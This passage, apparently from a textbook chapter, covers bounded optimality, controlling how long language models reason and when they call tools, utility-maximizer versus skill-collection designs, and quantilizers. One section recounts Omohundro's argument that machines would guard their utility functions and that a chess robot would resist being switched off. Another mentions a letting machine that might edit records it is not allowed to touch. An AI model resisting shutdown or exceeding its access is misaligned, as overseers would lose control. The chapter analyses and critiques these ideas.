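Finding the very best program is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. They borrow the idea from the theory of algorithms, which ignores constant differences in speed. A program meets this standard if, for some fixed number *k*, it does at least as well on a machine *k* times faster as any other program does on the original machine. This has to hold in the worst case for every sufficiently complex environment:

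$$V^*(l,\,kM,\,n) \ge V^*(l',\,M,\,n)\quad\text{for every program } l' \text{ and all } n > n_0$$

Here *n* measures how complex the environment is, and *V*\* is the program's lowest value in any environment of that complexity. A program that meets this standard needs only a faster machine to match other programs.

The looser standard allows a single program to handle any deadline. The designer finds a good program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and the machine runs them in that order. If the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds, the machine needs to have finished the 8-second program by then, because that program is at least as good as any 5-second one. Running all four programs takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on the original machine, but 3.75 seconds on one four times faster. The same speed-up is enough for any other deadline.

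When delay makes a result less valuable but there is no deadline, this program has no way to determine when to stop. Russell and Subramanian solve this by making it satisfice, with an aspiration level that the designer calculates from how quickly the result loses value.

### What the designer has to know

To find the best program, the designer needs to know:

- how often each kind of case will come up
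- how good each possible result is
- which procedures the machine can run, how long they take and how accurate they are
- how likely the machine is to run out of time at each moment.

The designer can learn some of this from experience. Suppose that, for each running time, training produces a reader whose accuracy is within 2 percentage points of the best possible, and the designer estimates that accuracy to within 1 point. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program is at most 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 points worse than the best one. They assume the designer already knows the running times and how often letters arrive.

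Some mistakes do little harm. If the next letter always arrives within 4 seconds instead of 10, the slow reader never finishes. The two readers together then sort 45 percent of the letters correctly, the same as the quick reader alone, while the slow reader alone sorts none.

The designer also has to decide how long to search for a good program, but a machine that sorts six letters a minute spreads that effort over 8,640 letters a day. The theory relies on each letter being a separate problem with a clear score. It is much harder to optimize a machine in advance if it spends days on one project, where early mistakes affect later work.

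### Controlling how long a language model reasons

Nobody can search through every program that could run on a modern data centre. Designers of *language models*, which write text one word or part of a word (a *token*) at a time, use rougher methods. A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses more computation when it reasons for longer. There are three main ways to control this:

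| Method | Who or what decides | What the decision can take into account | Extra computation for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | The user, beforehand | Experience with similar tasks | None |
| Router or controller | A separate program or model | The question, and sometimes the progress so far | Running the controller |
| Trained stopping | The model, as it reasons | The question and everything it has written | None, but somebody has to train it |

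An early attempt at the third method applied the value of computation directly. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, rewarded a model for reasoning that made the correct answer more likely and charged it for each token. For a question *x*, a correct answer *y* and a piece of reasoning *z*, the reward is

$$R = \underbrace{\log P(y\mid z,x) - \log P(y\mid x)}_{\text{how much the reasoning helped}} \;-\; \gamma\times\text{length of } z$$

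Here *γ* is the penalty per token. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without reasoning. A 50-token chain of reasoning raises this to 0.8, and a 150-token chain raises it to 0.9. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, the short chain scores 1.39 − 0.50 = 0.89, and the long one scores 1.50 − 1.50 = 0. The short chain is therefore better, although the long one makes a correct answer more likely.

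The researchers had the model write four chains for each training question, kept those with above-average rewards for that question, and trained the model on them. They repeated this five times with questions on science, common sense, mathematics and logic. They compared the method with showing the model worked examples and with STaR, a similar training method that rewards only correct answers.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
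|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Worked examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Rational metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Worked examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Rational metareasoning | 63.5% | 146 |

Models trained with rational metareasoning used 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens than models trained with STaR, and the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The metareasoning models also wrote much less on questions they could answer without reasoning, so they had learned to fit the length of their answers to the question as well as to be brief.

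Computing the reward requires the correct answer, so this method works only during training. Like the mail sorter, the finished model uses what it learned beforehand without calculating the value of each step. The test doesn't show that the model stops at the best point. The models were also small and generated only a few hundred tokens.

### Thinking past the answer

More recent reasoning models write thousands of tokens per question, and much of this seems to add nothing. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, using six openly available models and 963 questions on mathematics, science and programming. They had each model reason about each question 16 times, stopped each line of reasoning at many points, and had the model answer 16 times from each point. This showed how accuracy changed as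 each line of reasoning went on.

On average, accuracy first reached its highest measured level with 64 percent of the reasoning tokens still to come, and by the end it had fallen by 9 percentage points. More reasoning after the peak didn't always mean a larger drop. On competition mathematics, 79 percent of the tokens came after the peak and accuracy fell by 2 points, while on graduate-level science 61 percent came after it and accuracy fell by 17 points.

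Luck probably explains part of this fall, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose there are 32 cuts, a typical number in this study, and the model's true accuracy is 50 percent at every one. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut would score about 75 percent on average, so the model would seem to get much worse afterwards. The problem is smaller for questions that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

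Other evidence supports the basic finding. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reach the correct answer, keep reasoning and then abandon it, usually because their logic drifts or they reinterpret an image, and rarely because of bad arithmetic. *DyCon* (2026) found that the correct answer typically appears well before the end of the reasoning. However, a model may write the correct answer before it has good reason to prefer it to another candidate, so some of the later steps may be useful checking.

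Models can also think too little about a promising approach before giving up on it, even when they reason for a long time overall. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a 2025 study of this *underthinking* by Wang and colleagues. In wrong answers, models used more than three times as many tokens as in correct ones and switched approaches about five times as often.

The number of tokens is therefore a poor guide to when a model should stop. Whether it is still making progress may be a better one. According to *Know When to Stop* (2026), circular reasoning, in which a model rephrases earlier steps without making progress, was over four times more common in wrong attempts than in correct ones. Hard questions may lead to both circular reasoning and mistakes, so this doesn't prove that one causes the other.

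*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of these models, offers one explanation. The models' internal states contain signals of whether an answer is correct, but the models don't reliably use them to check their work early. If so, a controller that reads these signals could stop a model sooner than it would stop on its own.

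### How much better stopping could do

Guan and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of control could save if it always made the best choice in hindsight. A router could choose only between no reasoning and full reasoning for each question. A budget could set any limit for each question, and *early exit* could choose a separate stopping point for each attempt at a question.

| Perfect version of | Tokens allowed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
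|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71% | 73% |
| A budget for each question | 35% | 76% |
| Early exit | 14% | 81% |

Full reasoning scored 72 percent. The sizes of the differences between methods are more informative than their order, which is expected because early exit can reproduce any budget and budgets can reproduce a router. A question's difficulty is only part of the information a controller needs, since two attempts by the same model at the same question can go very differently.

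No real controller can match these figures, because it has to decide when to stop without access to the results of the alternatives. Luck affects the early-exit figures most, since that method picks the best measurement from each single attempt. Guan and colleagues tested one published method of each kind, and all three fell short of these limits. The token counts excluded the controllers' own computation.

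### What a higher effort setting buys

Companies often let users choose a model's level of effort, which works as a rough budget for computation. The same setting applies to easy and hard tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs K2-V2* gives figures for four settings of Grok 4.6, a model that SpaceXAI released in August 2026, including a score that combines results from a range of tests.

| Effort | Score | Reasoning tokens per task | Cost per task |
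|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 2,000 | $0.48 |
| Medium | 43 | 14,000 | $1.50 |
| High | 44 | 19,000 | $1.86 |
| Extra high | 44 | 20,000 | $2.32 |

Moving from low to medium costs about 13 cents per task for each point gained. Moving from medium to high costs 36 cents for one point, and moving from high to extra high costs another 46 cents with no measurable gain.

A user can treat this as Russell and Subramanian's case with a fixed cost of time, and choose the setting with the highest value after costs. Medium is best if a point is worth 20 cents per task to them, low if it is worth less than 13 cents, and high if it is worth more than 36 cents.

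The scores are rounded, so the real gain from medium to high could be close to zero or close to 2 points. They are also averages over many tasks, so extra-high effort may still help with some of them. A user with one type of work can find out by trying the settings on a sample of it.

### When to use a tool

Models can also choose whether to spend money and time on tools such as web search. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, break this choice into three questions: whether the model needs help, whether the tool would improve the answer, and whether the improvement is worth the money and time. They tested seven models with web search and a calculator on six tasks. Each model answered every task question without the tool, then with it, and then after choosing for itself whether to use it.

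These are the scores of three of the models when describing 500 people, places and other things from real chat logs. The column for random searching is calculated from the other scores. It shows the expected score of a model that searched equally often but chose the questions at random.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model's own choice | Same number of searches at random | Best choice in hindsight |
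|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (searched 30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (searched 56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (searched 32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The two smaller models did better than chance at choosing when to search. When Qwen chose for itself, it scored almost as well as when it searched every time, with 44 percent fewer searches. Searching was the best choice in hindsight 39 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 searched nearly that often, but it scored no better than if it had never searched. It seems to have searched on the wrong questions. The score it would get from the best choices in hindsight is partly luck, though, because its answers vary from one run to the next, so picking the better of two would raise the score even if searching did nothing.

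Searching can also make an answer worse. When GPT-OSS-120B could already give the facts reliably without searching, searching lowered the quality of its answer 32 percent of the time. When it couldn't, searching improved the answer 44 percent of the time.

A model that would score 0.9 without searching can gain at most 0.1 from a search. This limit is like the value of perfect information, and it is easier to estimate than the actual gain because it doesn't depend on what the search engine returns.

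Wu and colleagues trained small programs to estimate, from a model's internal state, how much it needs a tool and how much it would actually gain from using one. The estimates of need were generally more accurate than the models' own reports, and they improved results when the number of tool calls was limited. The estimates of gain weren't reliable. So a controller may do better with a simple rule that calls the tool when the model most needs help, without considering what the tool is likely to return.

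### A controller that uses part of the budget

An *agent* is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, and it faces more of these choices. Suppose it has a mathematical proof that looks sound except for one unchecked step. It could try to prove that step, ask for a check of the whole argument, or start again with another approach.

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent in which a controller makes these choices and separate workers carry them out. After each round of work, the controller goes through four stages:

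1. It updates a short summary of what the agent has established.
2. It proposes several things to do next, without being told how much of the budget is left.
3. It judges which proposal is worth its cost, given the remaining budget.
4. It writes instructions for the workers and chooses which earlier results they will see.

The third stage is a cost-benefit judgment in words, not a calculation of expected utility. The controller's and workers' calls to the language model all count against the same budget. The researchers compared this design with a simpler agent that had the same workers but chose each action in a single call, based on the full history of the task.

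In one test, the agents had to rebuild a computer program from its documentation and a copy that they could run but not read. The scores are the average percentage of hidden tests that the rebuilt programs passed:

| Model | Calls allowed | Staged controller | Simpler agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 400 | 64.1 | About 64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,200 | 71.5 | 63.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 400 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1,200 | 67.2 | 65.3 |

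With Opus 4.8, the controller raised the score by 2 points when the budget was large but lowered it by 6 when the budget was small, plausibly because its four stages used up calls that the workers needed. With the largest budgets, the staged controller did better in all 12 combinations of model and test, though sometimes by less than a point.

Some of these gains come from extra work rather than better choices. With GPT-5.5, the simpler agent stopped after about 18 percent of its 1,200 calls, while the staged one used nearly all of the same limit. Extra work doesn't seem to explain all the gains, because the simpler agent with Opus 4.8 went from 376 calls to 768 and gained less than 3 points. The researchers also changed several things at once, including the agent's memory, so the results don't show how much the four stages contributed.

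An agent that finds the correct answer can still fail by submitting a different one. Its chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{finds a correct answer})\times P(\text{submits it}\mid\text{found})$$

Suppose an agent finds a correct answer 80 percent of the time and submits it in 75 percent of those cases, so it succeeds 60 percent of the time. Another round of attempts might help it find a correct answer 84 percent of the time, which would raise its success rate to 63 percent. If better checking instead led it to submit the correct answer in 85 percent of the cases where it found one, its success rate would rise to 68 percent. Dahal and colleagues found that the controller was often much better than the workers at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but it still didn't always submit the right one.

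### Testing whether a controller earns its cost

Suppose the housing association uses a language model to answer applicants' questions. A quick answer takes 1 unit of computation and is right 80 percent of the time. A long one takes 5 units and is right 90 percent of the time. The association is considering a router that uses 0.5 units per question and sends 30 percent of questions for a long answer. In a trial, the answers given with the router are right 88 percent of the time.

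| Method | Correct | Cost per question | Net value if a correct answer is worth 50 | Net value if it is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always quick | 80% | 1 | 39 | 15 |
| Always long | 90% | 5 | 40 | 13 |
| 30% long, at random | 83% | 2.2 | 39.3 | 14.4 |
| Router | 88% | 2.7 | 41.3 | 14.9 |

If a correct answer is worth 50, the router gains 1.3 per question over the best fixed setting after its cost, and it would still be worth using if it cost up to 1.8 per question. If a correct answer is worth 20, the association should drop the router and always use quick answers, even though the router still chooses better than chance.

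A router can raise accuracy by sending more questions for long answers, even if it can't tell which ones need them, or by choosing the right questions to send. The random row separates these two effects. Here, sending more questions accounts for 3 of the 8 percentage points gained over quick answers, and good choices account for the other 5. In the search test, the same comparison suggested that GPT-5.5's choices added nothing.

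The association should compare methods by the resources they actually use, including the controller's computation and any delay. If one system leaves most of its budget unused, the association can run it several times, choose among the results and see whether this does as well as the more elaborate system, counting the resources used to choose. As with its lettings, the association should test the router on held-back questions, keeping all attempts at the same question together, as Guan and colleagues did.

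Trained stopping adds no computation per question, but the association would have to make up for the tokens used in training. De Sabbata and colleagues' method needed about 57,000 practice chains of roughly 200 tokens each, or over 11 million tokens. The larger model then wrote 107 fewer tokens per question than it did with worked examples, so the savings would match the tokens used in training after about 107,000 questions. This estimate counts only the tokens that the model writes, not the savings from shorter prompts or the computation for the training itself.

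A new model can change the result. Always searching raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 0.15, but GPT-5.5's by only 0.01. A router that was worthwhile with the first model could save very little with the second, so the association should repeat the test whenever it switches models.

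## Utility maximizers and collections of skills in machine design

Designers also have to decide whether a machine should calculate expected utilities at all. Suppose the housing association wants a machine to offer flats to applicants. One design stores a list of vacant flats, a probability for each thing that might go wrong with a tenancy, and a utility for each outcome, then offers the flat with the highest expected utility. The other design is a collection of separate skills, none of which gives a flat a total score. One routine rejects flats that the applicant can't afford, another checks for signs of overcrowding, and another passes unusual cases to an officer.

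If the association decides that quiet matters more than it had thought, it can change one number in the maximizer, and every later offer will reflect the change. In the collection of skills, somebody has to find and adjust each routine that deals with noise. But if the new number is wrong, the maximizer will repeat the mistake in every offer.

Most systems built on language models are closer to collections of skills than to utility maximizers. Nobody writes a list of options or a table of utilities for them. A model learns to predict text, and further training rewards some answers more than others. The training program maximizes a reward, but the resulting model may only have acquired many habits that earned high rewards. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, notes that engineers can use utilities to get a machine to perform a task even if the machine doesn't represent those utilities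 explicitly. Some agents add a planner or controller to the model, so one system can contain both designs.

A good collection of skills can make the same everyday choices as a maximizer, so telling them apart takes special tests:

- Do utilities fitted to some of the machine's choices predict its other choices, including choices between gambles?
- Does the machine work harder for outcomes that it ranks higher?
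- Does a new fact change every choice it bears on, or only the choices that resemble the machine's training?
- Does the machine's internal state contain something like a utility, and does altering it alter the choices?

### The argument from exploitation

Some researchers expect capable machines to become utility maximizers however people build them. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions. His reason, given in a talk that year and published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was that any other system can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return.

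His simplest example is a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it starts in Memphis and each trip costs $10. It goes to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis. Each trip takes it to a city it prefers to the one it left, but it ends up where it started with $30 less.

Competition in markets and in nature creates pressure to correct such mistakes, but only those that rivals are currently exploiting. A machine that can rewrite itself can also remove weaknesses that nobody has found yet, if this doesn't take too many resources. Omohundro concluded that such machines would become more like the rational agent of economics. He also thought they would protect their utility functions from change. Even a chess robot would resist attempts to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off.

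### What the theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet certain conditions. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that neither this theorem nor Savage's mentions exploitation. He explains that the results about sets of bets that guarantee a loss constrain only an agent's beliefs. To derive constraints on preferences from the risk of exploitation, one has to add assumptions about how the agent handles a series of trades.

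The most important of these concerns *completeness*, the part of the first condition that requires an agent to prefer one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them. An agent can instead have a *preferential gap*. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. If they had been indifferent, the dollar would have made them prefer the egg.

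A trader could try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, so it loses a dollar for nothing. It can prevent this by following a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. It doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so the rule doesn't make it act against its preferences.

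Thornley shows that this works in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The rule is explicit management because it isn't part of the agent's ranking of the options. An agent that follows it is safe from this kind of exploitation but doesn't maximize expected utility. The best exploitation arguments for the other conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent.

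Critics reply that Thornley attacks an overly strict definition of a coherence theorem, and that avoiding certain self-inflicted losses still requires a certain kind of consistency. That is true, but much weaker than the claim that every capable machine will maximize expected utility.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour. He finds the gap instead in the condition about mixing better and worse prospects. A machine that breaks this condition might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of disaster, and also a penny to avoid a 0.01 percent risk or any smaller one. Paying the same amount each time may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

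Bales also doubts that capable machines will avoid every possible exploitation. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

This board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Presumably the danger of someone exploiting this cycle is small in practice, or voting has benefits that outweigh it. An exploiter would have to know about the cycle and have the right things to trade. Swindlers usually rely on lies, threats or better information, which also work on consistent agents.

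Consistency also has drawbacks. Making a machine consistent takes effort that could go into making it better informed. If the machine describes the world in enough detail, perfectly consistent choice takes more computation than any computer can do. A machine with circular preferences may also have a reason to leave them in its successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a successor with the last preference reversed would pay to swap C for A, which the present machine considers a change for the worse. *AI prediction case study 5* adds that a machine might judge it dangerous to become a maximizer, because a maximizer sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out.

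Even if the argument worked, we could predict nothing from the fact that a machine maximizes expected utility unless we also knew something about its utilities. We can describe any behaviour as maximization by choosing suitable utilities. If a machine pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back, we can assume that it values a banana most at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Omohundro's chess robot resists the off switch because he assumes that its utilities depend on future games. A robot whose utilities depended only on making a good move in the present position would have no such reason to resist.

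Bales thinks development will still tend to push machines towards avoiding exploitation, especially in situations that they often meet and in which someone is likely to take advantage of them.

### When the options keep growing

In the exploitation argument, the machine's options and beliefs stay fixed during the trades. Suppose instead that a machine's awareness grows while it rents flats for the tenant. It holds flat B, worth 55, and pays a fee of 1 to switch to flat A, worth 60. It then reads in the lease that the owner may sell, which lowers flat A's value to 49, and pays another 1 to switch back. It now has the flat it started with and is 2 worse off, although it maximized expected utility at every step. An agent who knew about the clause could have collected both fees.

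Consistent preferences therefore don't protect a machine against someone who has thought of more possibilities. Unexpected events are a problem for Thornley's rule too. Suppose the machine swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, and the album unexpectedly burns. If the machine must then choose between the egg alone and nothing, the rule forbids both.

A newly discovered outcome also has no utility yet. The machine can estimate one and risk acting on a value that nobody has checked, or it can stop and ask, which takes time. The more options a maximizer discovers, the more likely it is that the one it ranks highest is one its designers never considered. Instructions alone may not limit a machine's options, because its designers can't forbid by name an action they haven't thought of, and a general instruction such as "stick to letting flats" leaves the machine to judge what counts as letting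 flats. Restricting access is a stronger measure. A letting machine without a password for the tenancy records may think of editing them, but it would have to get past the password protection to do so.

### Utilities inferred from a model's choices

Researchers have tested whether language models already choose like maximizers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted an average utility *μ* and an amount of noise *σ* to each outcome:

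$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function Φ converts the gap in utility into a probability, which is 50 percent if there is no gap and 84 percent if the gap equals the combined noise.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent if a coin toss decided each pair. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes. Simple programs could partly read the utilities from a model's internal state. But on open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60 percent of the time.

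The most disturbing finding was that GPT-4o's preferences seemed to imply an exchange rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated this rate from curves of the form *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate is *e* to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*, so a modest error in *b* can change it greatly. The figure is therefore better evidence that a bias exists than of its exact size.

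Later tests confirm that a single ranking can summarize many stated choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-back choices on average and at least 88.9 percent in every case. But a model may rank an outcome highly without working harder to get it, which the paper's full title calls a "utility-behavior gap". *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance and found no reliable effect. A machine that maximized these utilities should have responded if it believed its effort would affect the outcome.

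A good overall fit can also hide mistakes. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied outcomes in steps to test whether the preferences of 16 models moved in the right direction. On average, they did so at every step in only 58.1 percent of cases, even though a steadily rising or falling curve fitted the answers well (R² of 0.93). For example, a model might choose four increasingly generous offers 50, 60, 58 and 80 percent of the time. A rising curve fits these figures almost perfectly, but the model chooses the third offer less often than the second, which is less generous.

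*Incoherent Values?* found no sign that coherence grows with a model's size, whereas *AI Revealed Preferences* replicated the link that Mazeika and colleagues had found between coherence and capability. These results may be compatible, because Mazeika and colleagues ordered models by their scores on a knowledge test, while *Incoherent Values?* looked at the number of parameters. A small model can be unusually capable for its size if developers train it on a larger model's answers.

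Inconsistency matters in a different way when a maximizer gets its utilities from a language model. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested models' estimates of what a person would pay for things and found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. If a model estimates that the tenant would pay £900 a month for flat A and £850 for flat B, for example, it should estimate that she would pay £50 a month to switch from B to A. A planner that relies on such estimates may recommend a different flat depending on which question was used to get them.

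Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to explain the inconsistencies. They had seven openly available models compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. If a model has one ranking and the same amount of noise for every item, its choices must satisfy

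$$P(x \text{ over } z) \ge \max\{P(x \text{ over } y),\ P(y \text{ over } z)\}$$

whenever both probabilities on the right are at least one half. The models broke this rule by more than chance would explain in nearly all cases, and they still did so when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the items fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

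This conflicts less with the earlier results than it seems to. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, and unequal noise can break the rule without producing a cycle. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, with noise of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The model then picks the best over the middle one 92 percent of the time and the middle over the worst 63 percent, but the best over the worst only 74 percent. Noise of this kind cannot produce the cycle with the athlete, but a single ranking can still predict most choices if such cycles are uncommon.

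Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves like a board whose members each have a consistent ranking, with one member answering each question. In most cases this predicted held-back choices at least as well as a single ranking, and the biggest improvements were for the half-lives and the moral dilemmas. The table shows roughly how many rankings three of the models seemed to use:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City sizes |
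|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which is confusion about a fact. The researchers also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like separate rankings.

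The models have broad preferences that hold across many questions, but these preferences don't reliably determine what the models do. That fits a collection of skills with shared tendencies better than a single maximizer. But most of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices, and a model trained to pursue long projects could behave differently.

### Machines built not to maximize

Some designers avoid full maximization because it tends to pick options whose value the machine has overestimated. Suppose 100 flats are all worth 60, and the machine's estimates scatter around this with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 85, and it will belong to the flat the machine has overrated most. If the machine has overrated some dangerous options, it will tend to choose those.

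Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016 as a response. It starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what letting officers would do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by estimated utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to how common it was. No action can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among the officers:

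$$P(\text{harmful action}) \le \frac{P_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{harmful action})}{q}$$

Suppose the scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one action in 10,000 is harmful in a way the score doesn't reflect.

| Fraction kept | Average score | Highest possible risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 95 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 99.995 | No limit |

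Keeping the best 10 percent of options scores only 5 points less than maximizing. Keeping only the best 1 percent gains 4.5 points but allows ten times the risk, and a small enough fraction gives no protection.

The guarantee is only as good as the ordinary distribution. If officers often do something harmful that scores well, the quantilizer may do it more often than they do. Small risks also add up. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per decision, a machine that makes 1,000 independent decisions has a 63 percent chance of doing harm at least once, compared with about 10 percent for the officers. If a plan has many steps and the machine selects each step separately, the limits multiply, so it should rank whole plans instead. A quantilizer never picks an action that has zero probability in its ordinary distribution, which excludes dangerous inventions but also excludes good ones until somebody adds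 them.

An *aspiration-based agent* aims for a target instead of the highest score. Satisficing alone doesn't make a machine safe, since an extreme action can also be good enough. Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Jobst Heitzig and Joss Oliver described a more careful method in 2024. The machine calculates which average results it can still achieve from each situation. It then chooses actions, randomizing between them if necessary, so that the average result meets the target. It also sets a target for each situation that may follow, so that the overall average still meets the original target.

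Suppose a machine's target is 60 and its options are worth 55, 65 and 200, but the option worth 200 involves pressuring a neighbour to move out. The machine can toss a coin between the first two, which gives 60 on average. Many plans usually meet a moderate target, so the designer can have the machine choose among them by separate safety criteria, such as avoiding changes that are hard to undo.

Like Slote's house seller, this machine turns down improvements that it could have had without giving anything up. A target for the average also allows bad results, because an even chance of 0 or 120 meets the target of 60. Designers can add targets for other measures, but the machine still needs an accurate model of the situations it can reach. If the model is wrong, the machine may miss a target or meet it by harmful means.

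Robots with a toolbox of strategies go further and do without a single score. Olson (2025), in *Constructivist Robots Assembling Value-Based Decision Heuristics*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, objects that a weighted sum assumes the robot knows every option and every relevant cue. It also requires a common scale for values as different as speed and human life. His robot decides in a loop:

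1. It assesses each option by a set of cues.
2. It combines the assessments, without having to reduce them to one number, and ranks the options.
3. A stopping rule accepts the result or starts another round with different options or cues.
4. If no options or cues are left, the decision fails.

Each step is a separate module. An automated theorem prover, a program that draws logical conclusions, finds which modules fit together and assembles them into a complete strategy. Olson tried three strategies on a simulated household robot looking for a book in an apartment. This test can show that the parts work together, but three strategies on one task are too few to show that a robot would choose well in a real home.

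A designer who avoids a common scale still has to make trade-offs. A robot that puts human safety above everything else, however small the risk, might never move, because every movement carries some risk. If it ignores risks below a certain level, somebody has to choose that level. The toolbox does make it easy to report failure, whereas a maximizer always picks one of its options, so it can ask for help only if its designer has included that as an option.

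### Inspection, predictability and performance

An explicit maximizer is easier to inspect if people can understand its inputs. If it offers an applicant the wrong flat, the association can see whether the probability, the utility or the list of flats was at fault. This advantage mostly disappears if a language model supplies the numbers. In a toolbox, an inspector can find the cue that settled a decision and test each rule separately, but 50 rules form 1,225 pairs that might conflict. The skills inside a language model aren't separate modules, so inspectors must rely on its behaviour and partial readings of its internal state.

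Someone who knows a maximizer's options, beliefs and utilities can predict its choices even in unfamiliar cases. But if they are slightly wrong about the utilities, its choices may surprise them badly, because it will go as far as it can in the wrong direction. A collection of skills is usually predictable in familiar cases, but may apply the wrong skill in a new one. If a model switches between rankings as Chawla and colleagues suggest, two applicants in identical circumstances could also get different offers. A quantilizer's choices vary too, but its designer knows the limits of the variation.

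A maximizer should perform best when designers can list the options, estimate the odds from plenty of data and trust the score it maximizes. Simple rules can do better when data is scarce, as the tests of take-the-best showed, and learned skills can handle applicants' letters that nobody could turn into a table. The association can combine all three methods. A language model reads the letters and suggests suitable flats, fixed checks remove any the applicant can't afford, and a small expected-utility calculation ranks the rest. An officer approves each offer, and the machine has no access to anything else.

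The association can compare this system with simpler ones on lettings held back for testing. It should also change one fact at a time in each case, such as the rent or the number of children, and check that the offers change when they should and only then. If the calculation responds correctly but the suggested flats don't, the fault is in the list of options, and better utilities won't fix it.
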